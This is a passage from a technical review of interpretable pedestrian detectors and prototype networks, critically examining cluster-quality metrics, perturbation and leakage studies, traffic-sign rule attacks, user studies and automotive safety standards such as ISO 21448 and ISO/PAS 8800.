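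On synthetic images, CPD's silhouette is 0.29 and the baseline's is 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over random subsamples. A score of 0.29 means roughly that the distance within a group is 71% of the distance to the nearest other group, so the separation is weak. The dissertation doesn't specify whether the background counts as a group. If it does, it may account for much of the low score.

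Feifel also reports two other standard measures and says that both confirm the improvement, but only the first clearly does. The Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, rises from 0.30 million for the baseline to 0.70 million for CPD. The Davies–Bouldin index hardly changes, from 1.61 to 1.60 (lower is better). It is based on how much each group overlaps with the neighbour it overlaps most, so the most easily confused groups may be no better separated than before.

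### Cluster quality at different percentiles

Feifel's own measure, cluster quality, uses distances to the concept vector. Let $a^*$ be the distances from the vector to representations of its own body part, and $b^*$ the distances from the vector to the background. With $Q_q$ for the value below which a share $q$ of the distances lies, the score is

$$CQ_q=\frac{Q_{1-q}(b^*)-Q_q(a^*)}{\max\{Q_{1-q}(b^*),\,Q_q(a^*)\}}$$

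The strictest version, with $q=0.99$, compares the 99th percentile of the heads' distances from the head vector with the 1st percentile of the background's distances. If 99% of heads lie within 0.3 of the vector and only 1% of the background lies within 0.9, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. The version with $q=0.5$ compares the two medians, so medians of 0.1 and 1.0 would give a score of 0.90.

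The dissertation reverses the difference in the numerator, which would give well-separated clusters a negative score. Its formula for the mean over the body parts also omits the division by the number of parts. The published averages match a correct calculation, so this second mistake is only in the printed formula.

| Network | Test images | 99% | 95% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | synthetic | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
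| CPD | synthetic | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CPD, trained on synthetic images | real | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| ConDA | real | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

On synthetic images, CPD's median scores for individual body parts range from 0.82 for arms to 0.90 for legs, so training didn't neglect any of them. The baseline's scores for individual parts range from 0.43 to 0.58.

But the rows for CPD and ConDA can't be right if all three columns use the same formula and the same data. Moving from the 99% version to the median can only reduce the body-part distance and increase the background distance, so the score must rise or stay the same, as it does for the baseline. In the other three rows, the score drops by as much as 0.18 from the 95% version to the median.

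The reversed sign doesn't explain this. With the printed formula, the values in every row would have to decrease or stay the same from left to right, but those in the baseline and both rows for real images don't. Reversing the column order doesn't make the rows for real images fit the formula either.

The strict scores are more suspicious. CPD's body-part map overlaps the labelled arms of nearby people by 85%, so the network almost certainly misses more than 1% of arm positions. These lie beyond the critical distance, the largest distance at which CPD accepts a part. For a score of 0.91, 99% of the background would then have to be more than eleven times the critical distance away, but the separation loss is almost zero by three times that distance. CPD's clusters are probably tighter than the baseline's, since the plots and the silhouette both suggest this, but the exact values are unreliable.

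Even a correct strict score would miss many dangerous mistakes, because it leaves out 1% of the background. A full image has 131,072 positions, and 1% of them is about 1,300. A lamp post 40 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall covers 500 positions, so CPD could classify two such lamp posts as legs in every image without affecting the score.

### What the t-test establishes

Feifel also tested whether the mean distance to each concept vector differs between its body part and the background. He used only correctly recognised body-part positions because their distances are closer to a normal distribution. He drew the same number of background positions at random, paired them with the body-part positions and applied a two-sided paired t-test. The difference was significant at the 1% level for all four parts.

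This result was almost guaranteed because CPD recognises a head only if it lies within the critical distance. Using only recognised heads therefore selects for small distances, while most of the background lies further away.

The number of positions also makes the test very easy to pass. Its statistic divides the mean difference by the standard deviation over the square root of the sample size $N$:

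$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma/\sqrt N}$$

With a million positions, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean difference of 0.001, $t$ is 5, above the threshold of about 2.6. Feifel doesn't report $N$, but a single nearby pedestrian can cover hundreds of positions, and the validation images contain 11,700 pedestrians.

Neighbouring positions aren't independent either, because they cover largely the same part of the image. Suppose the million positions come in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They then carry about as much information as 10,000 independent positions, and $t$ falls from 5 to 0.5. The pairing doesn't correct for this. A paired test is meant for measurements that belong together, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after treatment, and a head position is unrelated to a randomly drawn piece of road.

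CPD's differences are probably large enough to remain significant after any such correction. But a difference in means doesn't show that two groups are well separated. If heads had a mean distance of 0.4 and the background a mean of 0.5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of the background would lie closer to the head vector than the average head does. The test would still give a significant result with a large sample. The baseline would almost certainly pass the test too, since its median cluster quality of 0.52 means that its median body-part distance is only about half that of the background. The share of background positions within the critical distance, with an error margin from resampling whole images, would be more informative.

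### Changes in light and colour

Feifel also used cluster quality to test robustness, altering synthetic images in four ways and measuring how much CPD's scores changed. Changing the brightness, the only alteration also used in training, made no measurable difference, and neither did changing the saturation. Changing the hue had the largest effect. It lowered the strictest score from 0.91 to 0.80 and the median score by 0.04, but left the 95% score unchanged. He concludes that CPD is fairly robust on average. The results support this for the arrangement of the latent space, but they rely on the same doubtful percentiles. For example, changing the contrast raised the 95% score by 0.06 but slightly lowered the other two, which is odd.

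The dissertation doesn't report the strength of the alterations or the baseline's results, so the concept vectors may not contribute to the stability. It also doesn't report how the alterations affect the miss rate. In its opening example, an ordinary detector misses a pedestrian directly in front of the car once salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) covers the image, but the four alterations don't include this noise.

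### Scoring a network on its training goal

The main objection to these comparisons is that they are circular. Unlike the baseline, CPD is trained to reduce the distances from body parts to their vectors and to push the background away, and cluster quality measures these same distances.

The baseline may not need a compact cluster to tell heads from background. Suppose its heads lie at (1, 5) and (1, −5) and its background at (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). An output layer that uses only the sign of the first number classifies all four points correctly. But the centre of the heads is (1, 0), and its squared distance is 25 to each head point and 29 to each background point, so the cluster quality is only 0.14. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a network confuses heads with background. On synthetic images, the baseline's body-part map is nearly as good as CPD's.

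Feifel acknowledges that anyone could calculate cluster quality for an ordinary network, but argues that the result would mean something different. The designer of CPD states in advance what structure the latent space will have and which loss terms will produce it, and the measurement then confirms this. For an ordinary network, nobody knows what produced the structure, so any connection to the training is a guess.

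This reply is partly convincing. Engineers routinely test components against the specifications they were built to meet, and those tests aren't considered circular. Training can also fail to reach its goal. PPD's losses were also meant to produce clusters, but they left pedestrians and background almost equally far from the prototypes. The results on real images are more informative than those on synthetic ones, because CPD had been trained only on rendered pedestrians and its median score still reached 0.69.

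But the reply only justifies checking CPD against its own specification. It doesn't make the comparison with the baseline (0.85 against 0.52) fair, or show that the specified structure makes a detector safer.

### Cluster quality and detection errors

If the structure matters to safety, networks or images with better clusters should have fewer errors. Feifel cites two earlier papers that link structured latent spaces with robustness and generalisation, but they concern face recognition and general classification. In their work on domain adaptation, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster claim that interpretable networks inspired by such methods generalise better to real images. Their experiments support this much more strongly for the body-part map than for the miss rate.

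The dissertation doesn't test whether cluster quality predicts errors, but its published results allow a rough comparison of the two. The error measure is the filtered log-average miss rate for clearly visible people nearby, with all false alarms counted.

| Network | Test images | Median cluster quality | Miss rate (%) | Body-part overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | synthetic | 0.52 | 3.76 | 90.00 |
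| CPD | synthetic | 0.85 | 3.45 | 90.96 |
| CPD, trained on synthetic images | real | 0.69 | 17.44 | 60.07 |
| ConDA | real | 0.83 | 8.26 | 66.72 |

On real images, the network with better clusters also misses fewer people, but ConDA's additional training on real images could have improved the clusters and the miss rate independently. On synthetic images, the networks differ greatly in cluster quality but have almost the same miss rate and overlap. ConDA on real images has much better clusters than the baseline on synthetic images, yet it misses more than twice as large a share of people.

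There is also little reason to expect a close link in CPD, because its concept vectors don't predict the boxes. They only affect which boxes are kept, through the rule that rejects a box without any body part. A better test would compare individual pedestrians to see whether CPD more often misses those whose heads and legs lie unusually far from the vectors. If it does, the distance could serve as a warning. Feifel's validation images would be enough for this test.

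In PPD, by contrast, the distances determine the centre score. Feifel gives no cluster quality for PPD, but it could hardly exceed 0.01, because nearly all distances are between 2.42 and 2.44. Yet PPD's miss rate for visible people nearby, 0.92% with all false alarms counted, is the lowest he reports for any of his detectors on real images.

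## Perturbation tests and human studies of the explanations

When a prototype network shows part of an image beside a patch from a training image, the viewer naturally assumes that the two are alike in the way that mattered for the decision. Tight clusters in the latent space don't guarantee this, because the feature extraction determines which images are close together. Researchers test the assumption by altering an image and checking how the explanation changes, or by asking people to work with the explanations. Most of these tests use photographs of birds, because ProtoPNet and many of its successors were trained to identify bird species.

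### Close in the latent space, different to the eye

An explanation by resemblance works only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ProtoPNets can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

They first showed that patches can be similar to the network but not to a person. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as a prototype of a head matched to the bird's head. A program then searched for noise that would raise the prototype's similarity $s$ in some other target area $T$, such as the stomach, and lower it in the original area $O$:

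$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}s_i-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}s_i$$

In each of 40 steps, the program adjusts the pixels in the relevant patches to increase this difference. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so people don't notice the change. For example, suppose the similarities are 5 for the head and 1 for the stomach, so the difference starts at 1 − 5 = −4. If the noise changes them to 2 and 6, the difference becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the explanation now compares the bird's stomach to a head.

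The network still assigned the altered images to the right species, so the attack didn't show up in its accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues tried the attack on the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 random images and counted an image as a success if at least one prototype moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 feature extractor and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, but someone reading the explanation couldn't tell which of the five matches had moved.

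In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to all training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A similar difference could arise by accident when a dataset combines images from two sources. The trained networks classified 80% to 82% of the test images correctly when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% when no images were compressed. The two test sets differ only in the images of the compressed species, so accuracy on those species must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

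The similarity scores dropped sharply as well, although the images look almost the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to recognise many species partly by compression artefacts in their images. The explanations did not reveal this, because they only showed a part of the bird beside a similar part of another bird. This failure is more worrying for driving than the one in the stomach experiment because it can happen without an attacker. If a carmaker collected most of its night images with one camera and most of its day images with another, a network could learn a similar shortcut.

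### The highlighted patch and its surroundings

ProtoPNet highlights a match by enlarging its 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image, keeping the top 10% of pixels and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains them. This treats each value in the map as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

The area of the image that a value depends on grows with every convolutional layer. With 3 by 3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten. Each time the network halves the grid, the filters in later layers span twice the width in the image. In a deep network, one latent representation can depend on the whole image.

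Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside its rectangle. For each test image, they took the prototype with the strongest match, left the pixels inside its rectangle unchanged and searched for noise in the rest of the image that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, no such noise could exist.

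They then compare the rectangle $b$ and the similarity $g$ with the values $b'$ and $g'$ after the change:

$$\text{location change}=1-\frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b\cup b'|}\qquad\text{activation change}=\frac{g-g'}{g}$$

If a square of 60 by 60 pixels moves 20 pixels to the side, the old and new squares together cover 4,800 pixels and share 2,400 of them, so the location change is 50%. If the similarity drops from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25%. A third measure is the number of prototypes of other species whose similarity rises above that of the original prototype.

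The table shows averages over three training runs on bird images. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool shares them between species. TesNet compares a latent representation with a prototype by projecting it onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
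|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

The similarity of ProtoPNet's strongest match fell by almost a quarter even though nothing inside the rectangle changed. The rectangles moved less than the 24% location change might suggest, since sliding a rectangle by about a seventh of its width produces a change of that size.

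These are worst-case figures, since the program searches for the most damaging noise. The noise is also strong, with a limit of 0.4, which would be about 13 times the limit Hoffmann and colleagues used if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The benchmark shows that a match can depend on its surroundings, but ordinary background changes would probably do less damage.

TesNet stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms, so they suspect that its robustness comes from measuring similarity by projection. Feifel chose distances for his pedestrian detectors, partly because people understand distances more easily. If Sacha and colleagues are right, distances may also depend more on what lies outside the highlighted patch.

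### Does a prototype keep to one part?

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced two scores that use labels for 15 bird parts, such as the beak, eye and wing. They place a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where a prototype matches best and list the labelled parts inside it.

For the consistency score, let $a_{j,i}$ be the share of a species' test images in which part $i$ lies inside the box of prototype $j$. With $M$ prototypes in total, the score is the share of prototypes for which at least one part reaches 80%:

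$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i a_{j,i}\ge 0.8\Big\}$$

Suppose a species has 30 test images. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 26 of them (87%) counts as consistent. A prototype whose box contains the wing in 12 images, the belly in 10 and the feet in 8 doesn't count, because its most frequent part appears in only 40% of the images.

The stability score measures how often the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to each image. If the box contained the beak and an eye before the noise but only the beak afterwards, that image counts as unstable.

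| Network (with ResNet-34) | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |

ProtoTree's accuracy is 12 points lower here than in the previous table, so the two groups must have trained it differently. ProtoPNet's consistency ranges from 15.1% to 31.6% across five feature extractors. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of its prototypes are not interpretable and that hand-picked pictures are unreliable evidence. Porta and colleagues report similarly low scores for prototypes in street segmentation, about a third for both consistency and stability.

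The more accurate networks in the table also tend to be more consistent. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes have higher accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that a network makes mistakes when it compares a head with a stomach. This is plausible, but good feature extraction could also improve both scores independently.

A prototype can be meaningful despite a low consistency score. One that responds to yellow feathers wherever they appear would fail the test, although a person could easily name what it detects. A prototype that always matched the head but responded to compression artefacts there would pass, even though its explanation would be misleading. The box also covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is enough to include several parts of a bird's head.

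Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) try to separate these problems in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They apply 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and the newer PIPNet. They add mild random noise outside the highlighted area and measure the effect on the display, the similarity map and the similarity score separately. If only the display changes, the drawing method is at fault, but if the similarity map changes too, the network itself uses the surroundings.

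They also test a combination of small changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with slight noise, blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality. This compression is much milder than the 20% quality in Hoffmann's experiment and closer to what happens in a camera. One of their four datasets shows animals, and they split it so that the backgrounds differ between training and testing. This can reveal prototypes that respond to the landscape instead of the animal. Splitting street images in a similar way, for example by whether pedestrians stand near a kerb, would be a useful test for PPD's unnamed prototypes.

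Schlinge and colleagues trace each similarity score back through the layers to the pixels with prototypical relevance propagation, which, unlike simply enlarging the similarity map, takes the feature extraction into account. They describe this method as post-hoc, so the last step of the explanation relies on the kind of method that inherently interpretable networks were supposed to replace.

### Replies and repaired designs

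Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and describe their paper as a call for caution. Adversarial noise also fools ordinary networks, so the fault lies in the feature extraction and not in the prototypes. But prototype networks, unlike ordinary ones, are supposed to show the real reason for a decision, and a weakness in the feature extraction is enough to make them fail at this.

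Several repairs change the training. The table gives results for birds with ResNet-34, in percent.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | images in which noise can move a prototype | 93.0 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 58.8 |
| Masked training images | activation change | 23.7 | 5.0 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Masked images and alignment loss | activation change | 23.7 | 1.7 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
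| Huang's two modules | consistency | 52.9 | 70.6 | 82.3 | 84.0 |

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with noise designed to fool it, reduces accuracy by about 21 points, and the attack still works on more than a quarter of the images.

Masking takes much less computation than the alignment loss. Sacha and colleagues cover one to six random rectangles in about half of the training images with noise or grey, so that the network has to recognise parts without their usual surroundings. To compute the alignment loss, the program feeds the image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40%. Masking alone achieved most of the improvement and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. However, the two repairs together hardly helped ProtoPool,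 whose location change fell from 31.8% to 30.0%.

Huang and colleagues started from a revised ProtoPNet, so their starting value in the table is higher. One of their modules makes the deep layers preserve the similarities between image positions from the shallow layers, which are still closely tied to individual pixels. The other lets each prototype count only towards its own class. This would also remove a weakness of ProtoSeg, whose class scores depend on a hundred or more prototypes of other classes.

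PIPNet addresses the gap between how a network measures similarity and how people judge it. It is trained to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for compression, which was to compress each training image with a probability of 50%. The networks then classified 76% to 78% of the test images correctly when none were compressed, and 75% to 77% when those of the 100 chosen species were. This is close to the accuracy of ordinary ProtoPNets, although compression still changed the similarity scores somewhat. However, an engineer has to suspect that compression is a problem before adding it to the training, and the explanations in the original experiment gave no reason to suspect it.

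### When a concept score carries extra information

Named concepts have a related problem, the leakage already seen in semantic bottlenecks. Later layers can use information in a concept score beyond what the concept's name indicates.

Suppose a network has a concept score for "red", with labels that only distinguish red from not red. It gives stop signs a score of 0.95 and speed-limit signs 0.85. Both count as red, so the concept score is perfectly accurate. But the next layer can separate the two signs with a threshold of 0.9. The explanation for both signs is "red: yes", although the network is using the shape or the writing, which has slightly altered the score.

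Leakage can also make manual corrections misleading. An engineer who sees a score of 0.85 for an obviously red speed-limit sign might change it to 1 to see how the network responds. The network would then classify the sign as a stop sign, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that it confuses the two signs because of their colour.

Leakage would explain why Losch and colleagues could segment streets with concepts unrelated to streets, and why random words worked surprisingly well as concepts in another experiment.

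There are several remedies, each with a drawback:

- Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. It also removes legitimate doubt, such as a score of 0.55 for a faded sign. Losch and colleagues' networks lost a great deal of accuracy when a softmax merely compressed the weak scores.
- The layer that predicts the class can learn from the true concept labels instead of the network's scores. It then has no opportunity to learn that 0.85 means a speed limit. On the other hand, it also doesn't learn to cope with mistakes in the scores.
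- Freezing the concept layer, as Losch and colleagues do, keeps later training from putting more hidden information into the scores. Later layers can still use whatever is already there.
- A penalty during training can limit each concept score to information about its own concept. Almudévar and colleagues propose this, on the grounds that ordinary concept bottlenecks never restricted the information in the first place.
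- Adding the missing concepts, such as "octagonal" and the word "stop", reduces the incentive for leakage because the network can get the information openly. This requires more labels, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

To detect leakage in the example, an engineer could change a sign's shape while keeping its colour and check whether the score for "red" changes. Ordinary photographs don't allow this test because real stop signs are always octagonal.

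### Attacks on rules about traffic signs

Artificial images of traffic signs would make such a test possible. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) generated 7,227 small ones for another purpose in *Attack logics, not outputs*. Each image combines one of five shapes, one of five colour schemes and a symbol with a random background. The set includes a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow triangle with a speed limit of 100. A program trained on photographs of real signs couldn't learn to distinguish the octagon from the word "stop", because the two always occur together.

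Concept probes are small linear classifiers trained on the generated images and attached to the inner layers of an already trained network. One probe estimates whether the sign is octagonal, and another whether it is red. Unlike a semantic bottleneck, the probes are post-hoc, and the network's prediction doesn't pass through them.

Dankworth and colleagues then look for small changes to an image that make the network's outputs break a rule, for example that a red octagon is a stop sign. They combine the outputs with fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1 and can use the minimum for "and". The degree to which an image violates the rule is then

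$$V=\min\big(P_{\text{red}},\;P_{\text{octagon}},\;1-P_{\text{stop sign}}\big)$$

With invented probabilities of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagon and 0.95 for stop sign, the violation is 0.05. If an attack lowers the stop sign probability to 0.1 without changing the other two, the violation rises to 0.8. Another rule requires a stop sign to be octagonal. An attack on that rule can leave the class at "stop sign" and only keep the probe from detecting the octagon. An ordinary attack is designed to change the class, so it wouldn't search for this contradiction.

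They tested the attacks on handwritten digits, on a standard collection of German traffic-sign photographs and on a biased copy of that collection. Each image in the biased copy has a small coloured rectangle on its left side, with a different colour for every class, so a network can classify the image from the rectangle instead of the sign. They then retrained the networks on an equal mixture of normal and attacked images. The table shows how well networks trained on the biased copy performed on the original images, which apparently have no rectangles. The F1 score, given in percent, combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of signs found.

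| Network | No retraining | Retraining with ordinary attacks | Retraining with attacks on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 52.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| M3 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-8 | 29.6 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| Vision transformer | 13.2 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| VGG-16 | 68.9 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Retraining with attacks on rules did slightly better than retraining with ordinary attacks for three networks and equally well for two. Ordinary attacks achieved nearly all of the gain, though Dankworth and colleagues call the improvement significant. For ResNet-8, the 2-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Retraining with rule attacks also gave less protection against ordinary attacks. On attacked images, the vision transformer scored 67.6% after retraining with rule attacks and 88.5% after retraining with ordinary ones.

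When the class and a probe contradict each other, the probe may be wrong rather than the network's reasoning. The probes stayed fixed during retraining, and some stopped working. In VGG-16 trained on the normal signs, the F1 score of the circle probe fell from 100% to about 45% with either kind of attack. The retrained network still classified signs very well, so it had presumably moved or lost the information the probe relied on. Anyone who retrains a network with named directions should therefore recheck the names.

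Counting how often a network satisfies the rules isn't a reliable test either. If the network never detects an octagon, it can't violate the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign. Dankworth and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy the rules very well while relying on the coloured rectangles, and they don't use this count as their main measure. The same attack would be more informative on a network that computes the class from its concepts, because the concept scores would be part of the decision.

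### Whether people can use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the network and still be useless to the person reading it. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues studied how useful explanations are to people, with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, the saliency method Grad-CAM, and BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches.

In one task, the participants rated how similar a prototype and the matching image region looked. In the agreement task, they saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for several possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The prototype networks classified birds, and few people know bird species well enough to answer without help.

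The explanations made people trust the predictions, even wrong ones, but didn't help them enough to tell which were correct. This is bad for a safety application because a reviewer would feel more confident without catching more errors. Both the saliency method and the networks designed to be interpretable had this problem. Schlinge and colleagues also conclude from such difficulties that prototype networks are not yet reliable enough to help people make decisions.

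*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of this study. People differ greatly when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, so the ratings may be unreliable. The study also assumes that every part of an explanation makes sense on its own. It sorts the prototypes by class and hides their similarity scores, although many of these networks use prototypes of all classes together and weight them by those scores.

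The most substantial objection is to hiding the scores, because a ProtoPNet explanation is incomplete without them. But if participants had seen a total of 10.9 for one species and 6.2 for another, they could have chosen the higher number without looking at the birds. The study would then have tested whether people can compare numbers, not whether the resemblance convinces them. A study could show the scores to one group, hide them from another, and give a third group only the prediction.

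### From birds to streets

The only driving images in these experiments are Dankworth's traffic sign images, each cropped to show one sign. Sacha, Huang and Schlinge also used Stanford Cars, but that dataset is for telling car models apart, not for driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues noted that user studies with driving images are missing too.

The experiment with the head and the stomach would affect a pedestrian detector such as PPD differently. ProtoPNet uses only the highest similarity for each prototype, so a match can move without changing the predicted species. PPD makes a separate decision at every position. If noise moved a match from a pedestrian to a lamp post, PPD would miss the pedestrian and report the lamp post as one. PPD's explanation is therefore tied more closely to its output, but the same noise is more dangerous. PPD may also be easy to disturb, since its squared distances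 for pedestrians and background differ by less than 1%. A simple test could show whether small changes to an image are enough to overcome that difference.

Dependence on the surroundings could be worse in traffic. A bird usually fills much of its photograph, whereas a pedestrian 40 metres away covers a small part of a street image. The latent representation at the pedestrian's position probably draws on a large area of road, pavement and parked cars. Some of this context is useful because people walk on pavements, but a detector that relies on it may miss someone in the middle of a motorway. Masking the surroundings of labelled pedestrians and measuring how the similarity to each prototype changes would show how much PPD depends on this context.

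The results of *HIVE* may carry over least to driving. Its participants depended on the explanations because they couldn't identify the birds themselves. An engineer who looks at a missed pedestrian can see the mistake without an explanation, but wants to know its cause. A study for driving should therefore give engineers errors with planted causes, such as the coloured rectangles on the traffic signs, and measure how often the engineers find those causes with and without the explanations.

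## What interpretable design adds to a safety argument

A carmaker that wants to put a pedestrian detector on the road has to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. This takes more than low miss rates and explanations that engineers can use. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes how engineers build a safety case by splitting a claim into sub-claims and supporting each with evidence. For a car that drives itself in town at up to 30 km/h, the sub-claims might be that the detector finds nearly all pedestrians within stopping distance, that it still does so at dusk and in rain, and that the car's other systems compensate when it misses one.

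A safety argument based on tests alone needs a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that its detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 clearly visible pedestrians nearby, a carmaker would need to test it on about 30,000 independent pedestrians, even if it missed none of them. Feifel's group of such pedestrians in Cityscapes has 416. Darkness and snow would each need their own sample. Interpretable design is meant to let engineers get part of their confidence from knowing how the network reaches its decisions, as they do with ordinary software.

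### Faults, insufficiencies and AI

The standard ISO 26262 covers faults, in which part of the car stops working as specified, such as a loose camera cable or a software bug that discards an image. But a detector can also miss a pedestrian at dusk while every cable, chip and line of code works as specified. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers the risk from such weaknesses, called functional insufficiencies.

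ISO 21448 matters more than ISO 26262 for a perception network, although ISO 26262 still applies to the code that prepares the images and processes the output. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard but doesn't define any for AI functions.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components. It gives guidance on safety requirements, data, testing and "assurance arguments", its term for structured safety arguments. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO issues quickly, ahead of a full standard.

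All three documents are changing. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and its revised vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft in March 2026. The second edition of ISO 21448 was also a working draft by July 2026, according to the project entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. One successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, is planned as a full international standard with general requirements.

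In his dissertation, Feifel writes that existing safety standards don't require interpretability. He describes ISO/PAS 8800 as under development, although ISO had published it a year before his defence. The introduction and table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention interpretability either. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied and change too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable, so the document focuses on principles for a project-specific argument. A carmaker that uses an interpretable network therefore has to show for itself how this reduces the risk. One annex, on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, is close to Feifel's problem.

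### Requirements for a latent space

Feifel's own answer came from aviation. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, developers break high-level requirements into low-level ones and write the code from those. For example, a high-level requirement might be to warn the crew when the aircraft flies too low, and a low-level one might be to compute the height above ground ten times a second. Developers record the links between the two levels and the code in both directions, so a reviewer can check that the code implements each requirement and find any lines that serve none.

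Tracing requirements to source code is not enough for a neural network. The code defines the layers and the training procedure, but whether the network recognises a pedestrian depends on millions of parameters that no programmer wrote. In 2021, Feifel and colleagues therefore proposed using interpretability to divide the network into parts with known functions, so that developers could also trace requirements to the learned parameters of those parts. They name a 2018 paper by Vincent Aravantinos and Frederik Diehl as the closest earlier work.

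Their example is CSPP, the first version of the detector with prototypes. The single high-level requirement is that the latent space shall be interpretable. They derive six low-level requirements from it:

| No. | Low-level requirement | Learned parameters behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latent space has an explicit structure | prototypes |
| 2 | Latent representations capture features of a pedestrian's centre | prototypes |
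| 3 | Confidence scores come from interpretable reasoning | prototypes |
| 4 | The threshold for accepting a detection comes from training statistics | prototypes, normalisation layer |
| 5 | The contributions of several classifiers combine linearly | prototypes, weights of the centre layer |
| 6 | The size of a detection comes from the latent representations | prototypes, weights of the height layer |

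Their traceability matrix also links the requirements to the source code for the network architecture, the distance measure, the loss, the rule that assigns each labelled pedestrian to a latent representation, and the step that removes duplicate boxes.

### One requirement from top to bottom

Requirement 4 concerns the decision itself. Feifel and colleagues justify it by saying that the network must learn how similarities to the prototypes are distributed in the training data, so that it can determine when a similarity is high enough to indicate a pedestrian.

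The four prototypes, with 256 numbers each, serve as reference points. The normalisation layer stores the mean and spread of the similarities to each prototype, or eight numbers in total. In the source code, the network architecture defines this layer and the distance measure provides its input. An engineer can therefore trace the stored mean for prototype 2 to the code that defines the layer, and check the value by recomputing it from the training images.

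CSPP's weighted sum of these similarities has no added constant, so a position with average similarity to all four prototypes has a sum of 0 and a probability of 50%. In the experiments, the program accepts detections with a probability above 10%, which corresponds to a sum of about −2.2, so a position with only average similarity would count as a pedestrian. This needn't cause many false alarms, because a minority of very similar positions can raise the average well above the similarity of a typical piece of road.

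But Feifel and colleagues set the 10% by hand. The network learns the scale for the threshold from the training data, but the threshold itself is a fixed number that does not appear in the matrix. CSPP therefore meets requirement 4 only in part, although the paper describes the threshold as learned. The trace is still of some use here, because a reviewer can follow it straight to the layer where this discrepancy appears.

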